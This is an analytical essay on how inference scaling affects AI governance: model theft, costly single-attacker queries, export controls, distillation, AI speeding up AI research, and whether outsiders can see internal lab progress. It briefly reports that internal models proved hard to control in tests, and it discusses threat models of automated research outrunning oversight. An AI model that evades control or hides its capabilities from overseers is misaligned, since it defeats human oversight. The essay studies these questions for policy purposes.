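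Instead of stealing a closed model, a thief could download a slightly older open equivalent, so the gap between open and closed models is a better guide to what a theft is worth. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post comparing 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune their models to questions they have never seen, so the longer estimate may be closer to the difference in everyday use. On cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, and the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

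Stealing a released model thus gives a thief a lead of perhaps four to ten months over someone using one that can be freely downloaded. That lead might be worth a great deal to a state planning a cyberattack, but it would not be to a company that wants to automate its customer service. Stealing a model that a lab has not released would give a longer lead.

Open-weight models have become more useful since Ord wrote, despite the cost of running them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Users don't need their own chips, because any cloud company can host an open-weight model and sell access by the token. They still have to pay for inference, but Kimi K2.6, an open-weight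 model with a trillion parameters, was about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. Epoch AI calculated that $300 would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi or 5 million from Opus.

### Someone who needs only a few answers

Ord added an exception in October 2025. High inference costs give much less protection against someone who wants only a few very good answers and can afford to spend heavily on each, such as someone seeking the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

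Suppose a company serves Kimi K2.6 to 10 million people who each ask 10 questions a day, while an attacker runs the same model on 100 hard questions and uses 100,000 times the normal amount of inference for each. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can generate about 400,000 tokens a second with this model when inputs are short, or about 35 billion a day.

| Use | Number of answers | Tokens per answer | Total tokens | Hardware |
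|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service, short answers | 100 million a day | 1,000 | 100 billion a day | 3 racks, all day |
| Public service, 100 times the inference | 100 million a day | 100,000 | 10 trillion a day | 290 racks, all day |
| Attacker, 100,000 times the inference | 100 in total | 100 million | 10 billion in total | 1 rack for 7 hours |

The hundredfold increase is a serious problem for the company, which now needs about 21,000 chips instead of about 200. The attacker's whole project uses a thousandth of what the company now uses in a day. Even if long inputs slowed the rack fortyfold, the attacker would need it for less than two weeks. At about $12 per million tokens, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Kimi, the attacker would pay $120,000, or $1,200 a question.

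The attacker does have to run many attempts in parallel. At each generation step, the chips read the model's parameters from memory, about 500 gigabytes here, and one read can serve hundreds of requests. By Epoch AI's idealised formulas, a rack would generate only about 1,150 tokens a second for a single request, but more than 600,000 in total for about 870 requests at once. At the single-request speed, one unbroken chain of 10 billion tokens would take 100 days.

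A test by Epoch AI comes close to Ord's exception. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3 autonomously built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security patches that had not yet reached users to work out which flaws they fixed. At Kimi's prices, $1,000 would buy about 80,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, so the spending per attack was not far below the 100,000-fold increase Ord had imagined. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and an ordinary criminal could afford such an attack.

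However, software attacks are much easier to test than pathogens, because an attacker can try each one on a private copy of the browser and discard the failures. There is also little sign so far that such abilities have caused widespread harm. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes surveys from June and September 2026 that found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. These surveys could easily miss a small increase or attacks on companies.

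Ord's exception implies that a model's parameters may remain dangerous for years after it stops being competitive, because a determined user can make an older model more capable with extra inference. A lab may therefore need to keep protecting a model after better ones are available, whereas it could relax that protection if the danger came only from mass use. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer can't take back the copies.

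### Better answers for those who pay

For the first year or two of commercial chatbots, anyone could get the best AI available for $20 a month. Ord compares this with Andy Warhol's remark about Coca-Cola, that the president drinks the same Coke as everybody else and no amount of money can buy a better one. Inference scaling changes this because users can pay for more of it. They might spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy question. Developers can't adjust pretraining in this way, because a bigger model costs more to run on every task.

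By the time Ord wrote, OpenAI had already introduced a subscription at ten times the usual price. Whether such tiers spread depends partly on how many people buy them. If a fifth of customers move to a tier that costs ten times as much, that tier brings in twice the revenue that all the customers provided before. If only a twentieth move, it brings in half the original revenue, and each further tier is likely to be less worthwhile than the last.

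By 2026 the largest differences in access were between workplaces. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers to use up to $300 of tokens a day, about 450 times the daily cost of a $20 monthly subscription. Epoch AI also says that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, doubled roughly every month in autumn 2026. These figures measure spending, and 450 times the spending may produce work worth much less than 450 times as much, but they support Ord's view that people with more money can now buy much more help.

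If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller models. It doesn't expect those users to end up with worse AI than before, because small models keep improving. The inequality would be that they get new abilities later. A delay of some months would do most people little harm, but it could matter a great deal in trading, litigation or military planning, where one side benefits from being ahead of the other.

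Ord worries more about the AI companies themselves than about rich customers. A lab could decide to use a million times the normal amount of inference on an important task of its own, or its government could ask it to, without ever selling that level of service.

### Whether smaller companies get a better chance

Ord also thinks inference scaling could leave more room for small AI companies. A software firm spends heavily to write a program and almost nothing on each additional copy, so the biggest seller can charge little and take most of the market. He told Wiblin that the AI business might become more like making hammers, where most of the expense is in the metal and labour for each one, and a small manufacturer doesn't pay much more per hammer than a large one.

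Anthropic's reported 40% gross margin in 2025 fits the comparison with a hammer maker, because it implies a cost of 60 cents for every dollar of sales, while an extra copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to produce. Unlike a hammer maker, though, an AI company also has to spend billions of dollars a year on research to stay competitive, and it still has that fixed cost on top of the new cost of inference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year.

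Inference has economies of scale too. Chips can serve hundreds of requests each time they read the model's parameters, so a company with many customers can keep its racks full at all hours, while a small one pays for chips that sit partly idle. A small company can avoid this by renting access to someone else's racks, but the owner will then keep some of the profit.

So far the industry has become more concentrated. Epoch AI notes that the top labs still don't use most of the world's AI compute, but OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. At those rates OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic is probably growing even faster. Small firms have more room in hosting and adapting open-weight models, where someone else has already paid for the research.

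Wiblin suggested that if many companies offer similar models, the profit will go to whoever makes the scarce chips, and Ord agreed. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI computing power, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The chip market is more concentrated than the model market, so a few hardware companies could still hold a great deal of power even if entering AI services becomes cheaper.

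### Data centres, export controls and customer checks

In training, thousands of chips work on the same parameters and have to exchange results constantly, so companies put them in one place. Answers to different users are independent, so a company can produce them wherever it has spare chips. The same is true when a model makes many attempts at one problem. Ord compares this to giving ten employees the same project and choosing the best report, since the ten don't need to share an office.

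Ord infers that the industry will depend less on enormous data centres, and so governments will lose influence. A site that needs its own power plant also needs permits, and a government could approve them faster in return for more openness about a company's models. Ord thinks the United States had this opportunity and asked for very little. Officials could also learn who was training a frontier model by watching the largest sites. If many smaller sites and suppliers can provide the computation, Ord expects monitoring of data centres to work less well, along with export controls on chips and "know-your-customer" rules, which make cloud companies check who is renting from them.

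Companies have continued to build enormous sites anyway. According to Epoch AI, the largest known in mid-2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle. It had about 1.1 gigawatts of power, computing power equal to 700,000 H100 chips and a capital cost of $35 billion. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an H100, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that, so a single training run can't be the only reason for the site's size. Anthropic also needs compute for experiments and customers, and may plan much larger runs. Inspectors still have a few very large sites to watch, but activity there is harder to interpret if the same chips train models one day and serve customers the next.

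Ord's premise can also lead to the opposite conclusion about export controls. If most of the cost of AI comes from running models, a country with few chips can have an excellent model and still be unable to run many copies of it. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. With equally good models, the chips in the United States could do about seven times as much work as those in China. When most of the cost was in training, a country that trained or stole one good model could have used it widely at little cost, so the difference in chips would have mattered less.

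Smuggling weakens the controls more for training models than for running them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though it doesn't prove smuggling. At New Carlisle's cost per chip, which includes the buildings, $3 billion would pay for the equivalent of about 60,000 H100s. A single developer with all of them could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days, but the chips would have less than a tenth of New Carlisle's capacity to run models. Controls that let this many chips through can't stop a country from training a strong model, but they can still limit how much the country uses it.

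A chip's location doesn't reliably show who benefits from it, because customers anywhere can use a chip in Virginia. Export controls therefore depend on customer checks, which are easier to apply to large users. A provider will notice a client who wants 20,000 chips for a year and can ask what they are for. Ord told Wiblin that tracking chips and checking cloud customers might still give governments some control over dangerous uses, even if compute thresholds failed. But the attacker in the table needs one rack for an afternoon and evening, which looks to a cloud company like any other small order.

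## How fast risk may grow, and whether outsiders could see it

A government that can't spot an attacker renting one rack for an evening might also miss an AI company improving its best model for months without releasing it. Ord thinks this danger depends on where developers use their extra inference compute. If they use it mostly to serve customers, each new level of ability reaches the public at a high price. But if they use it inside the lab to train better models, progress could speed up while few outsiders know.

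### When human-level AI costs more than people

Under the old pattern of scaling, the first human-level systems would probably have been much cheaper to run than human workers are to employ. Their developer could have hired them out at a large profit and spent it on chips to run more copies, which would have earned still more. Inference scaling weakens this loop, because each tenfold increase in reasoning can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord suggests that human-level systems might at first cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and political leaders could see them at work, before the systems transformed the economy.

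The systems might also be slow. Dario Amodei has estimated that AI works at 10 to 100 times human speed. A model that needed 100 times as much reasoning to reach human level would then work at a tenth of human speed to full human speed. Ord admits that "human-level" is a loose idea, since AI is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. He suggests asking, for each job, whether the first system that does it better than a person costs more or less than that person's wages.

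This period might not last long. Epoch AI estimates that prices have fallen 13-fold a year on benchmarks. At that rate, a system that cost ten times a human wage would cost the same as the human in about 11 months, or in about 17 months if prices fell fivefold a year. Researchers could run many experiments in that time, but most legislatures would struggle to write a law and bring it into force.

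High prices also do little to slow the use of AI in AI research, because a lab may be willing to pay more than a human wage to get ahead of its competitors. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for 20 hours of human work at the $120 an hour that METR assumed for a software engineer. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below list prices, but its example shows that a lab can make heavy use of AI that most employers would find too expensive.

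### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

The simplest way to use inference during training is to produce better text for pretraining. Ord thinks good text is scarce, even though the web holds about 30 times as much unused text as it took to pretrain a GPT-4-level model. He cites court documents about Meta, whose Llama 3 team turned to LibGen, an illegal library of copyrighted books, because it could not match GPT-4 otherwise. A reasoning model can write proofs and programs until some pass a test, or draft and edit essays and keep the best. It can also grade human documents so that the lab can discard the worst. Ord doesn't expect this alone to change governance much, since it mainly lets developers resume scaling up pretraining.

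He is more concerned about iterated distillation and amplification. A lab amplifies a model by giving it a lot of extra inference. It then distils the result by training a new model to give equally good answers without the extra inference. The new model becomes the starting point for the next round.

DeepMind used this method in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go without using any human games. For any position, its neural network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. The network started with random parameters, so both outputs were useless at first.

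The program amplified the network by combining it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves and replies. Before each move, the search used the network thousands of times to select moves to explore and evaluate the positions they led to. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way. It then adjusted the network so that the moves it chose without searching came closer to those chosen by the search, and its estimates of winning came closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the program played another 25,000 games.

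After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was better than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for months before beating the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this took about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes on average.

Players' strength in Go is measurable on the Elo scale, where a gap of *Δ* points gives the stronger player an expected score of

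$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

AlphaGo Zero's final rating with search was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. When the final network chose each move without searching ahead, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

The final network was rated 2,130 points lower without search than with it, so by the formula the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. DeepMind had distilled enough ability into the network to match a professional, but the program still needed a lot of inference in every game to be far better than any human. A language model trained this way might likewise give very good quick answers and still depend on long reasoning for its best work.

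### Whether the method would work for language models

Ord imagines starting with a model such as GPT-4o, letting it reason at length as o1 does, training a new model to reach the same answers directly, and repeating the process. If each round took much less time than a new pretraining run, a lab could improve its models quickly.

The savings would be large. Suppose a lab generated 10 million answers of 100,000 tokens each, a trillion tokens in all, and used them to train a model that could answer equally well in 1,000 tokens. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would need 10 trillion tokens a day at the greater length, so the shorter answers would save a trillion tokens in about two and a half hours of normal use.

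Go is unusually well suited to the method, however. The rules settle who has won, and a computer can follow any line of play exactly. Language models' work can be checked about as clearly in programming and formal mathematics, but in law or business strategy a longer answer might be more persuasive without being more correct. A new model would then learn the old one's mistakes and repeat them in the next round's training data. Ord acknowledges that the method might produce superhuman ability in a few fields with clear checks without improving models generally.

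He also lists ways it could fail altogether. Each round might take too long or need a larger model than the last, or the engineering might take years. The gains might also run out quickly. If the first round raised a model's score by 5 points and each later round added 80% as much as the one before, the total gain could never exceed 25 points. If each added 95% as much, the limit would be 100. A successful first round therefore doesn't show how far the process can go.

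In his October 2025 revision, Ord added that nobody had seen a lab make repeated rounds work for language models, which he thought was a reason for caution. Developers do use single rounds, for example to distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 on o1's output, but the losses it published for the two base models are almost identical. If o1 improved o3, it did so after pretraining rather than by giving o3 a better base model.

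The evidence from 2026 is more suggestive. OpenAI's base models improved quickly, and the company found that they could do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Successful distillation would have that effect, but so would better training methods or better human text. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published enough about its training data for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

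### AI agents that do AI research

A lab can also use AI to improve AI by giving agents some of its researchers' work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. Researchers presumably hand over the tasks they think an agent can manage, so the 46% doesn't mean that agents could do nearly half of all research.

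Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

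More output per researcher does not necessarily make models improve faster. METR looked for evidence of faster improvement during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff saw internal test results, figures on training compute and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. They tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

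The twofold figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other labs' models. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, a twofold acceleration means AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while the 1.4 estimate means about 1.3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, so the lower result is at the top of his range.

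Some of the acceleration may instead come from reasoning models. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures of ability it examined, and attributed this to reasoning models. If Anthropic got its main benefit from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, part of Anthropic's speedup would be a one-off gain. METR's guess about the role of AI assistance is meant to separate these causes, but METR has not published its reasons.

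### How much faster researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a twofold acceleration would be more dramatic than it sounds. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Capabilities depend on effective compute, which grows because labs use more training compute and because researchers find better algorithms. If *c* is the growth rate from compute and *m* the growth rate from algorithms, the total is

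$$g = c + m$$

To double *g* without faster growth in compute, researchers have to raise *m*, the algorithmic part, to *c* + 2*m*, which is 2 + *c*/*m* times its previous rate. Cotra estimates this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and how much of it comes from AI. The growth rates Ord used in *The Scaling Paradox*, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, give a multiple of about 3.3.

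Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so doubling their labour doesn't double the rate of discovery. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, in which case the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling that rate would then take four to nine times as much labour. The table shows how much this multiple depends on her assumption.

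| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed for 2 times the discoveries | Labour needed for 3 times the discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 8-fold | 27-fold |
| One-half (Cotra) | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| Two-thirds | 2.8-fold | 5.2-fold |

Cotra raises her final figure to perhaps 10-fold, because researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speedup, 12-fold, from internal models. But people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and the calculation starts from the uncertain twofold estimate.

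The same square root limits the gains from further automation. With compute for experiments fixed, doubling the pace of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour. This resembles the diminishing returns Ord found in scaling, except that copies of an AI researcher may be much easier to add than data centres.

The next question is whether the process speeds itself up. If one improvement doubles the speed of research and the next takes 1.5 times as much work to find, it arrives in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long to arrive, so the intervals between improvements grow even though better models still make research easier.

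Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that he became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He thinks the twofold speedup rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. Compute could still become the limit later, especially if some algorithms can only be discovered or tested at a larger scale. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, though its analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the material Anthropic withheld.

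### What outsiders can see

Ord worries that existing rules would miss rapid progress inside a lab. A model improved through heavy use of inference during training would probably exceed the EU's compute threshold, but he notes that the main duties begin only when a company places it on the EU market. Until then, the company could greatly improve its best model without telling anyone. Politicians and voters couldn't try the model, so they would have less reason to support new rules, and its release would be a greater shock.

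The EU might know something, because the Commission expects companies to notify it when a model passes the compute threshold, even during training, and the Act may cover models they never release. But officials can learn little about what a model can do from a notice about compute.

California's SB 53 also ties its public report to a model's release, but it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This partly addresses Ord's concern, but the public doesn't see the summaries, and the law doesn't cover models below its compute threshold.

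Some AI companies already have internal models more capable than their public ones. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had models far more powerful than those they had released, and had found them hard to control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees did not think the companies could safely release the strongest. Anthropic's published scores suggest a smaller gap. Its internal model from November scored about 7 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's capability index, about four months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. The index may not measure the abilities that worry employees, and the companies may have other models they have not described.

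Labs can also get more out of a model than their customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute on their own tasks as ordinary customers do. This is an offhand estimate, but by Ord's rule of thumb, that much extra inference would be equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude more pretraining. An outside test of a released model could therefore accurately measure what customers can do with it but greatly underestimate what the lab can do with the same model.

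Outsiders may need data on internal models to tell whether progress has sped up. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with little change in pace otherwise. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and made a single jump a less convincing explanation. METR's November tests, which Kinniment and colleagues describe, covered only public models.

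An Anthropic policy depends on noticing this kind of acceleration. Its threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

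METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so readers of the public report would have learned more from the estimate and its range than from a statement of whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

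Ord wants companies to be required to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why public disclosure would be difficult. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, saying this was meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace might help its competitors do the same. But the redactions leave readers to trust conclusions they can't check, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

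Confidential disclosure to a government would avoid some of this conflict. Officials could examine the training data, internal test results and forecasts, while the public received a short summary of the findings. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. He also praises the company for allowing the investigation, which no law required it to do. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown.

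### How soon AI could transform the world

People disagree about how much time is available for such rules. In March 2026, Ord forecast a median date of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world and double the pace of science. His 80% interval was 3 to 100 years, which leaves about a 10% chance that such AI arrives before March 2029 and about a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He has also argued that the poor returns to RL are a reason to expect transformative AI later, since companies would lose one of their main ways of turning compute into better models.

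Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give much earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

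METR's investigation was the biggest reason for their change of mind. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a chance below 4% that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They now estimate that it is. They tried several ways of projecting the recent data forward:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
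| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 |
| A straight-line projection of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| A projection of how many research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| An exponential projection of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods behind these similar dates are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic and its staff report about themselves, so one error could make several of the dates too early. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that staff may overestimate their speedup, and their full model gives later dates when they also assume that AI was adding only 20% to the pace of progress in May. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is closer to 1.4-fold, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

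Different definitions only partly explain why Ord's forecast differs. A company could automate its research some time before AI doubled the pace of science as a whole, because laboratory work, manufacturing and clinical trials take time. But AI that could do all white-collar work is close to what Ord describes, and he gave that at most about a 10% chance of arriving by a date more than a year later than the one Lifland and colleagues use. He made his forecast eight months before METR's report and before most of the year's improvement in pretraining.

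Ord's argument about RL is also weaker if automated researchers can keep finding better algorithms, because a lab could then improve its models without scaling up RL. The argument would regain much of its strength if labs ran short of compute for experiments. Automated researchers could propose far more ideas than any human team, but they would have to wait for chips to test them.
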